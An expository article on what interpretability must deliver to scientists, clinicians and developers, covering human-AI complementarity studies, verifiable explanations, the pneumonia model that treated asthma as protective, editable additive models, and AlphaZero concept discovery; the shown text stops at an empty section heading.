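# What interpretability must deliver in science, medicine and debugging

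## Why people need to understand a learned model, and what they can be shown

A learned model is a computer program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from data. A developer picks a general form with many adjustable numbers, then runs a training procedure that changes the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. If the form is simple, a person can read the finished rule. In a neural network, the rule is spread across millions or billions of numbers that mean little individually, and even the people who trained it usually cannot tell by inspection why it gives one answer and not another. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out what a model has learned and why it produces its outputs. An explanation is anything a person is shown that accounts for an output or a behaviour, such as a curve, a marked-up image, a paragraph of text or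 a few similar cases.

What people need to see depends on their job. A scientist who trains a model on measurements asks what regularity it has learned and whether that regularity holds in the world, so she wants a claim that an experiment could refute. A clinician with a risk score asks whether to act on it for this patient. A developer whose model misbehaves asks what causes the fault and what change would fix it. *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, by Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, gives a longer list of such questions. In that list, medical researchers ask how variables relate to one another, clinicians ask which earlier patients the present one resembles, and developers ask whether the variables that drive the model make sense.

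*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on what "interpretability" means, starts from the fact that standard test scores need only the predictions and the right answers. Anyone who also asks for an interpretation must therefore have some aim that the score leaves out. One of the essay's examples is a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on these pictures may learn to call every orange thing a basketball, and it will still do well on further pictures from the same set. A clinician also needs to know where a model makes its errors. She loses nothing by deferring to it if it errs only where she would err too, but if it errs on patients she finds easy, someone should be watching. An overall accuracy of 90% is compatible with either case.

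### What people know and what a model knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, represent what humans know (H) and what a machine knows (M) as two overlapping regions. A machine "knows" something, in this shorthand, if its network encodes the information internally and can use it to solve a task. Some knowledge is shared (M∩H), some is only human (H−M), and some is only the machine's (M−H). They criticize nearly all interpretability research for staying in the overlap, because it translates whatever the network does into ideas people already have. They focused instead on M−H, taking chess concepts from the self-taught program AlphaZero and trying to teach them to grandmasters.

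The scientist is interested in M−H. The clinician also has to deal with H−M, because she may know things that never reached the model, such as that the patient looks grey or that the scan went badly. These are called broken-leg facts, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict quite reliably who goes to the cinema on a Friday, but someone who knows that a man has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction for him. To use a broken-leg fact well, the clinician has to know whether the model's output already reflects it.

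Developers need an addition to the picture, which has no region for false things that a model has learned. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is unrelated to what the model is meant to detect, like the orange of the basketballs. Schut and colleagues define a concept partly by its usefulness for a task, and a shortcut is useful on the training data. A shortcut and a discovery therefore look much the same from outside, since both are patterns that the model uses and that no person put there. Telling them apart generally requires human input, such as knowledge of how the data was produced.

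### A thousand patients

A small example can show what an explanation is worth. A clinician and a model each give a yes/no diagnosis for the same 1,000 patients. The model is right on 900 and the clinician on 850. Both are right on 780 patients, only the model on 120, only the clinician on 70, and neither on 30.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 780 | 70 | 850 |
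| Clinician wrong | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

With only two possible answers, the clinician and the model disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. This happens for 190 patients, 70 where the clinician is right and 120 where the model is. They agree on the 30 patients where both are wrong, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistake. The number of patients she gets right therefore depends on how she resolves the 190 disagreements. If she always follows the model, she gets 780 + 120 = 900 right. If she flips a coin at each disagreement, she gets 780 + 95 = 875 on average, and if she could always pick the right side, she would get 970.

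To beat the model alone, she must choose correctly in more than 120 of the 190 disagreements, or 63%. Suppose she picks the right side 60% of the time, whether that is hers or the model's. She then corrects 42 of the model's 70 errors but wrongly overrules it on 48 of the 120 patients it had right, and finishes with 894 correct, six fewer than the model alone. Although she can tell better than chance when the model is wrong, the patients would do slightly better if she always deferred to it.

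If *r* is the number of overrides that fix an error and *w* is the number that spoil a correct answer, the total is 900 + *r* − *w*. An explanation helps by increasing *r* − *w*. It can do this by helping her tell the 70 from the 120, or simply by making her more trusting, so that she makes fewer overrides of both kinds. If she halves both, *r* falls to 21 and *w* to 24, and the total rises from 894 to 897. Her accuracy has improved although she is no better at spotting errors, and greater trust alone can never raise the total above 900.

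Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that when the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree, the pair beats the AI if and only if the human's overrides are right more often than wrong. They then looked at seven clinical studies in which clinicians first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then decided. The pair did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone in three of the seven, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate than the AI on their own. In a study of knee scans, the AI was right 80% of the time and the radiologists 76%. The radiologists kept their own reading against the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times, and the pair's accuracy was 77%. In a study of colorectal lesions, the AI was right 73% of the time and the endoscopists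 77%. The endoscopists kept their own answer against the AI's 1,205 times and were right 954 times, and the pair's accuracy was 80%.

In the four failures, clinicians usually kept their initial answer when the AI disagreed, with little ability to tell when it was right. Those who started with the right answer kept it against wrong AI advice in roughly 85% to 91% of cases, and those who started with the wrong answer kept it against correct advice in 59% to 84%. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes the habit of correcting it, but the clinicians seem to have kept that habit. An explanation could have helped them only by showing which disagreements the AI was right about.

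### How often the combination wins

The evidence that people working with an AI rarely outperform the better of the two alone extends well beyond seven studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combination did clearly better than people alone (*g* = +0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

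The average combines gains and losses. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (+0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Two tasks from a single experimental design show this difference, with the AI 73% accurate on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the combination was 69% accurate, below the AI. In classifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the combination was 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. It probably also matters that a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, because people default to their own opinion, which is the right default only when they are better at the task than the AI.

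The results also differed significantly between two types of task. Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options showed an average loss (−0.27), while open-ended creation tasks showed an average gain (+0.19, from 34 results) that was not distinguishable from zero. An estimated 97.7% of the variation between results came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise, so the pooled figure is a poor forecast for any particular clinic or laboratory.

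Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations made no significant difference to how people working with AI performed compared with people alone, or with the better of the person or the AI alone. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. They suggested that researchers put less effort into both.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated this work in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), using AI agents to find and screen studies of generative AI and extract their results. These studies hardly overlap with the earlier set. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). The confidence intervals of the old and new losses overlap widely, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown. There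 is also little sign that more capable systems have fixed the problem. The results should be read with some caution because the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and a second AI agent disagreed with 17% of the decisions on which full papers to include, mostly because it could not open the text.

Studies in which the AI explained its output showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The paper calls this analysis exploratory, does not correct for the number of factors tested, and reports no matching effect on whether people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. We would expect this pattern if explanations mainly lead people to put more trust in a model that usually outperforms them, as in the change from 894 to 897.

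Two further studies found no sign that explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, an effect at the edge of statistical significance. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to be more or less persuasive. These increased reliance on the AI but not average accuracy, because people became less discerning about when to follow it. People who read the persuasive versions were less likely to outperform the AI than people who saw only its prediction.

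In medicine, the evidence that explanations improve performance is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But many of these compare clinicians before and after they receive AI help, which doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Of the 13 studies of explanations and performance in a broader scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five reported improvement, six no effect and two harm. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* provides clearer evidence of a benefit. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explained advice, although 20 of them got worse while 34 improved.

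### Explanations that let a person check the answer

Explanations sometimes work, and a theory of when they do was available before the first meta-analysis. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't allow this.

Fok and Weld use a maze to show how an explanation can help a person check an AI's answer. Suppose the AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it and quickly see whether it works. She can then accept the sound answers and spend her effort on the others, so the pair can do better than she would alone, even if the AI is the weaker solver. Fok and Weld deliberately chose an example that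 resembles a familiar class of problems in computer science, those that are hard to solve but easy to check. However, a faulty path does not prove that the maze has no route to the exit. The drawing can also become less useful if the question changes slightly. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing one route will not help much when the task is to find the nearest of three exits, because the person would need to see the routes to all three.

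Highlighting the text that influenced an AI's answer lets a reader check the answer without reading the rest only if the highlighted text is enough to establish it. For example, a reader can confirm Einstein's birthplace from a highlighted encyclopedia sentence that states it. But when an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the praise, the reader still has to read the whole review, because it may end in disappointment.

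Checking an explanation for bad reasoning seldom helps, and Fok and Weld give two reasons why. A wrong answer often comes with a plausible reason, so nothing looks wrong. A right answer can also come with a bad reason, in which case the person may reject the answer, or at best has to start again with no time saved.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 pairings of a study with a task. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the person and AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In three more, they did outperform both without verification, but people did equally well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanation doesn't clearly deserve credit. In the five that allowed verification, the person and AI together always outperformed both. This evidence is suggestive more than conclusive, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations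 counted as verifiable after the studies' results were published.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a closer test in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked people to judge whether sentences written by the language model Gemini were accurate. An AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 where its confidence was lowest, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3%. So the researchers gave those sentences to people and varied what the people could see.

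When people saw the AI checker's reasoning and verdict, they scored 84% to 86% when the checker was right, against 71.3% without help, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they scored 79.3% when the checker was right and did no worse than unaided people when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). No other display helped people when the checker was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Leaving the confident cases to the AI and the rest to people who saw the quotations gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% when those people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone.

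This is close to what Fok and Weld would predict, since people can check a quotation but are mostly left to agree with a verdict that comes with an argument. But the gain disappeared once the raters had more practice. The quotations no longer helped, and the display with the AI's judgments and confidence made them less accurate. A verifiable explanation reduces the effort of checking, which helps less once people have learned to do the check themselves.

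*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses decision theory to add a second condition. An explanation can help only to the extent that it carries information about the right answer that the person does not already have, so one drawn wholly from what Schut and colleagues call M∩H cannot help. In a reanalysis of two earlier studies, explanations improved people's performance at detecting deceptive text. They helped little with judging sentiment, where they contained almost nothing readers could not see for themselves.

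Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions about single cases, where a model's output is harder to check than it is in science or debugging. A scientist can spend a year testing a hypothesis taken from a model, and a developer can change the suspected part and run the model again. A clinician has to decide the same day, often about an outcome, such as survival, that nobody can verify yet.

### The kinds of explanation

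An inherently interpretable model is simple enough in form for people to read directly, so it needs no separate explanation. A post hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method to an opaque model after training. In the table, an input variable is one item of data given to a model, such as age or a pixel, and activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output.

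| Kind | How it works | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently interpretable model | The model is a short rule list or a sum of curves, one per input variable, and a person reads it | Every prediction and the whole model |
| Influence scores | The method varies the inputs, or traces how sensitive the output is to them, and gives each variable a share of the result | Usually one prediction |
| Heat map | Influence scores for pixels, laid over the image as colour | One prediction |
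| Examples | The method retrieves the known cases that the model represents as most similar to the present one | One prediction |
| Counterfactual | The method searches for a small change to the input that would flip the output | One prediction |
| Probe | A small classifier learns to read some chosen piece of information from the activations | The model's internal representation |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A second network rewrites the activations as a few active components out of many, called SAE features, which people label by looking at what switches them on | The model's internal representation |
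| Written rationale | A language model, sometimes the same one that gave the answer, produces a text that justifies it | One prediction |

Each has its own weakness. People can't practically follow a list of thousands of rules, and even a short linear formula can mislead. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Imrie and colleagues point out that influence scores treat variables one at a time, although variables often act in combination. Examples don't show why the model treats two patients as similar.

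A counterfactual describes cause and effect inside the model, which may not match cause and effect in the body. Even if a lower blood pressure would flip the prediction, lowering the pressure might not help the patient. Many different changes may flip the same prediction, so a variable that the counterfactual leaves alone may still matter. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, and it finds only what somebody thought to look for. SAEs do not require anyone to choose what to look for in advance, but a person still has to decide what each component means, and the label may be wrong.

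An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. A convincing explanation may not be faithful, and this is clearest with written rationales. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a system in which one model chose actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, described the strategy in words. That training rewards text that resembles what people say, whether or not it matches what the first model computes.

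How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on the job. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, verifiability matters more. On their view, an invented justification is useful if it lets a clinician confirm the diagnosis, while the complete weights of a large linear model would be perfectly faithful but useless to her. A developer needs faithfulness more, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause will leave the fault in place. A scientist's need falls between these two. A mistaken account of a model can suggest a true hypothesis, which an experiment will still confirm, but the result is not evidence of what the model learned.

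The last column of the table shows the other distinction that causes trouble, between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model. Imrie and colleagues think clinicians need both, the first to judge the current case and the second to know what kind of tool they are using. Developers and scientists mostly use explanations of single predictions as evidence about the whole model. But twenty heat maps that all highlight the lungs are weak evidence that the twenty-first will too, and a fault that appears in one patient in a thousand will probably not appear in any of those twenty.

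## A pneumonia risk model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The plan was to predict each patient's probability of death, admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system.

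*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that multiplies each input variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results. AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

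The project also tried a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients, although without treatment their risk is much higher. The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the rest. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive.

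Caruana and colleagues state this cause as a fact, but Wang, Kale and colleagues, who later worked on the same model, call it a suspicion in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). Both teams used a dataset whose 46 variables include no record of treatment, so nobody can settle the matter from that data.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as dropping the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they had found the pattern only because a different program produced readable rules. The networks might have learned similar patterns about other patients that nobody could see. For instance, because doctors treat pregnant women aggressively, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It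 had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

### Why a held-out test could not reveal the fault

Developers normally test a model on held-out patients, whose records they kept out of training. The held-out asthmatic patients had also gone to intensive care. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic pneumonia patients would die at home and 5% die in intensive care. A model trained on the hospital's records learns the 5% risk. If the held-out records include 400 asthmatic patients, about 20 of them will have died, as the model predicts. A model that gave these patients the 20% risk they would face at home would predict 80 deaths and score worse on the test.

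To decide whether to admit a patient, the hospital needs the probability that the patient will die if sent home. From its records, it can estimate only the probability of death under the care doctors actually gave. More records from the same hospitals would make this estimate more precise, but they would not show the risk of sending the patient home. Testing at another hospital can expose a shortcut in an image model, but it would not help here if doctors there also send asthmatic patients to intensive care.

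Caruana (2017) later gave an audience the example of an imaginary model that was trained on a million patients and scored an AUROC of 0.95 on test data. He argued that the model would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

### A model made of curves

Caruana had worked on the original project. Two decades later he and his colleagues returned to one of its datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M, an inherently interpretable model with this form:

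log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death, and the left side is its log odds. The baseline *β*₀ is the same for everyone. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that turns the value of one variable, such as age, into an amount to add to or subtract from the log odds. Each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables, which a person can view as a coloured grid. Logistic regression is the special case with no pair terms and where every *f*ⱼ is a straight line.

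The program builds the curves gradually. It takes one variable, such as age, and fits a small decision tree, which splits the patients into a few age bands and calculates a correction for each band from the current model's errors. It adds a small fraction of each correction to the age curve, then moves on to the next variable, cycling through them all repeatedly. When the curves are finished, the program looks for pairs of variables that help account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia model kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the variation between the results to draw error bars around each curve.

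A variable's curve is easier to read if it contains everything the model attributes to that variable alone. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes a "purification" step that moves any effect a single variable can account for out of the pairwise terms and into that variable's own curve. The step is part of the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the Microsoft version of the method that *InterpretML* (2019) introduced.

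A doctor reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the corresponding points on the vertical axis. In the pneumonia model, age contributes about −0.27 points below 50, nothing at 70, +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. Each additional point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point.

The asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, a problem the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data had no recorded values in that range. The dataset listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it.

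A doctor can correct the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it above zero. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not push the predictions up or down overall. Editing the term leaves the other curves unchanged, whereas deleting the asthma variable and retraining could let correlated variables, such as wheezing, take over part of its effect.

### One patient's score

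The following example shows an 82-year-old woman with asthma, fast breathing and high blood urea, which can be a sign of kidney damage. The baseline and the points for age are close to those in the paper, and the other numbers are invented.

| Term | Original model | Asthma set to zero | Asthma redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Age 82 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| High blood urea | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
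| Fast breathing | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| All other terms | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Asthma | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| **Total (log odds)** | **−1.5** | **−1.1** | **−0.7** |
| **Probability of death** | **18%** | **25%** | **33%** |

The probability is 1 / (1 + *e*^−total), so a total of −1.5 gives 1 / (1 + 4.48), or 18%. If the hospital admits patients whose risk is above 20%, it would send her home using the original model and admit her using either edited model.

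The records do not show which edit is right. Setting the term to zero treats her asthma as irrelevant to her risk, and the +0.4 is a guess at how dangerous it would be without intensive care. Wang and colleagues chose zero when they edited the real model with a physician. They called this conservative because asthmatic patients may well be at higher risk than average, and said further experiments were needed to show whether the term should be adjusted more.

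### What the readable form costs in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared their models with logistic regression and with two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. They also made the same comparison on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 variables. The table gives the AUROC on held-out patients.

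| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Curves only (GAM) | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and pairs (GA2M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model scored highest on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees on readmission. The pneumonia differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The comparison omits the neural network from the 1990s, which, according to the paper, beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. That would put it slightly ahead of the GA2M. Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of its curves. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges for the logistic regression, and the GA2M lost about 0.01 when it had to use the same ranges.

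Two 2026 evaluations of EBMs also found little or no loss of accuracy. Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery*, predicted heart injury after operations at a hospital in Tübingen, Germany. They trained on operations from 2014 to 2021 and tested on those from 2022 and 2023. The EBM reached an AUROC of 0.730, against 0.703 for a random forest, 0.698 for boosted trees, 0.665 for logistic regression and 0.524 for a modified version of a standard clinical risk index. Monitoring the patients whom the EBM rated high-risk, instead of those whom the guidelines select, would have avoided 18.2% of the blood tests for heart injury. But the rates in the paper imply that it would have found about 570 injuries instead of 598.

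Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used data from 387,407 emergency visits to predict hospital admission. Two hours after arrival, the EBM scored 0.817, boosted trees 0.821 and logistic regression 0.742. The 0.004 gap between the EBM and boosted trees was statistically significant but very small. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, describes EBMs as methods that "sacrifice accuracy for explainability", which is too strong as a general rule.

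Both 2026 evaluations used past records, and Sailer and colleagues have yet to try their system in routine care. Both also have a version of the asthma problem. In Tübingen, only 9,824 of 296,928 surgical stays included the blood test that defines heart injury, so the model estimates risk among patients doctors chose to test. In the emergency study, the model predicts doctors' past decisions to admit, which depended on the hospital's habits as well as how ill the patients were.

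### Whether accuracy is enough

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with inherently interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consists of meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped far more because it let the team find and correct problems in the data.

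Rudin objects to post hoc explanations mainly because they cannot be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that always matched the opaque model would itself be a readable model and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation matches only 90% of the time, the user can't tell whether it is right about the present case. Rudin also thinks opaque scores are hard to combine with facts outside the model's data. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. In data from one Florida county, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

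She considers a legal rule that would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

The opposing argument is that people should trust a treatment or a model if it works when tested, even if they don't understand how it works. Medicine often does without that understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand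 means more missed diagnoses.

Someone who takes this view can also say that the pneumonia model was not faulty. It correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more care than they were getting. The mistake would have been to use it for a different decision that nobody had tested it for. Every recorded outcome depends partly on treatment, so correcting only the asthma term would not make the model estimate risk without hospital care.

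This explains well what went wrong, but testing alone is a poor way to discover the problem. The neural networks had done well on the usual tests, and the researchers were considering them for a clinical trial. The researchers found the problem before any patient was at risk because they could read the asthma rule. If nobody had read it, the trial might have exposed the problem only after asthmatic patients had been sent home and died.

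Rudin's claim about accuracy fits the 2015 results better than the choice the project's researchers faced in the 1990s, when using logistic regression instead of a neural network lowered AUROC by 0.09 on one of the datasets. Whether using a readable model reduces accuracy depends on whether someone has developed a good one for that kind of data.

Readability also did not ensure that people would notice every fault. The original project team had readable models but still missed the patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain. People tend to notice a term that contradicts what they know. If doctors treated very old patients less aggressively, the age curve would rise too steeply, and hardly anyone would find that strange. People can therefore find terms to investigate by reading the curves, but they need a trial or data on treatment to estimate the risk for patients who stay at home.

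### Where the curves mislead

A curve shows how the model uses one variable given all the others. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable and retraining would change the curves of correlated variables. Urea and creatinine, for example, both build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If training assigned most of the effect to urea, the creatinine curve would be nearly flat, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that creatinine doesn't matter. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) points out that training on one variable at a time in very small steps reduces this problem. But if the effect is then spread over both curves, each understates how much kidney failure matters.

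Some details of the curves have several possible causes. The pneumonia risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because retirement changes people's health insurance, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the oldest patients differently. It falls above 100, perhaps because of noise from the small number of patients that old, or because people who live that long are unusually resilient. Caruana and colleagues could not tell which of these effects were real.

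Experts who edit such details may remove true ones. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that lets a doctor reshape a curve on screen, see how the edit affects accuracy and different groups of patients, and undo it. They used it to raise the predicted risk for pneumonia patients over 100 to that of slightly younger ones. The edit affected 28 patients in their sample and wrongly moved two survivors into the high-risk group. The physicians accepted such errors because they worried more about denying care to old people who needed it.

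In a model of sepsis risk in children, the team considered replacing a bumpy stretch of the breathing-rate curve with a straight line. They decided against it because the line would have erased a plateau at rates common in children with bronchiolitis or asthma, who seldom need treatment for sepsis. Instead, they made a smaller edit that only stopped the curve from falling.

Experts can also disagree about whether to edit a model at all. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to work on a model of loan repayment that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense because these applicants may have little experience with loans, but two of those five removed the pattern anyway.

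Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to whether an edit to the model is right. Raising the predicted risk for patients over 100 lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, so a harmful edit that affects a small group could easily go unnoticed. And because the records reflect the care patients received, correcting the asthma term can lower accuracy just as deleting a true effect can.

The method also needs variables that are meaningful individually. The pneumonia model used only recorded findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. A curve for the brightness of a single pixel would be of little use, because the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung tissue in another. Text is similarly difficult because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images and that interpretability is much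 harder to define there. For such complex domains, she suggests models that work by comparing a new case with known ones.

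## Teaching chess grandmasters concepts found inside AlphaZero

Doctors could spot the asthma term in the pneumonia model because it contradicted something they already knew. Experts can't recognize a pattern that nobody knows yet in this way, so a readable model isn't enough for them to learn from it. The explanation has to contain something new, and an expert has to be able to learn from it and should then perform better without the model's help.

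In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to meet all of these demands in chess. The picture of overlapping human and machine knowledge comes from the 2023 preprint of this journal article. The team searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that people don't have, then taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Chess suits this because centuries of study give a fair record of what people know, and AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, without using human games.

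### From a line of play to a direction

AlphaZero chooses its moves in two stages. A neural network takes a position as input, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure then tries sequences of moves and replies, guided by those suggestions, and picks the line it rates highest. The resulting search tree contains that line and many others that the program explored and ranked lower.

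Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which is a vector *v* with one number for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its number in *v* and adding up the results, written *v* · *z*, scores how strongly the concept is present in a position. The team assumed that a good plan has a reason behind it, so the score should be higher along the preferred line than along a rejected one. Many vectors satisfy that, and they wanted one with as few active entries as possible:

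minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t* up to *T*

*z*ₜ⁺ is the activations *t* moves into the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is those *t* moves into the rejected one. The norm ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and minimising it tends to set most of the entries to zero. If the plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros satisfies every constraint as printed and has the smallest possible norm, so the team's program presumably required some minimum gap between the two scores.

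As a toy example of the constraints, suppose a layer has three activations and the preferred line must outscore the rejected one by at least 1.

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 3, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 4 | 0, +2, −3 |
| Second comparison | 4, 6, 2 | 3, 4, 1 | +1, +2, +1 |

With the first comparison alone, the smallest vector is (0, 0, −1/3), which makes the concept "a low third activation". The second comparison rules this out because its preferred line has the higher third activation. The smallest vector that fits both comparisons is (0, 1/2, 0), which picks out the only activation that was higher in the preferred line both times. Schut and colleagues also added comparisons to rule out wrong candidates, using rejected lines that branch off at later moves.

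Real layers are much bigger. The two that the team searched have 16,384 activations each, while the comparisons for a concept come from the lines around one starting position. With so many activations, some vector will nearly always fit the comparisons, whether or not it means anything, so finding real concepts depends mostly on the filters.

### Teachable and new

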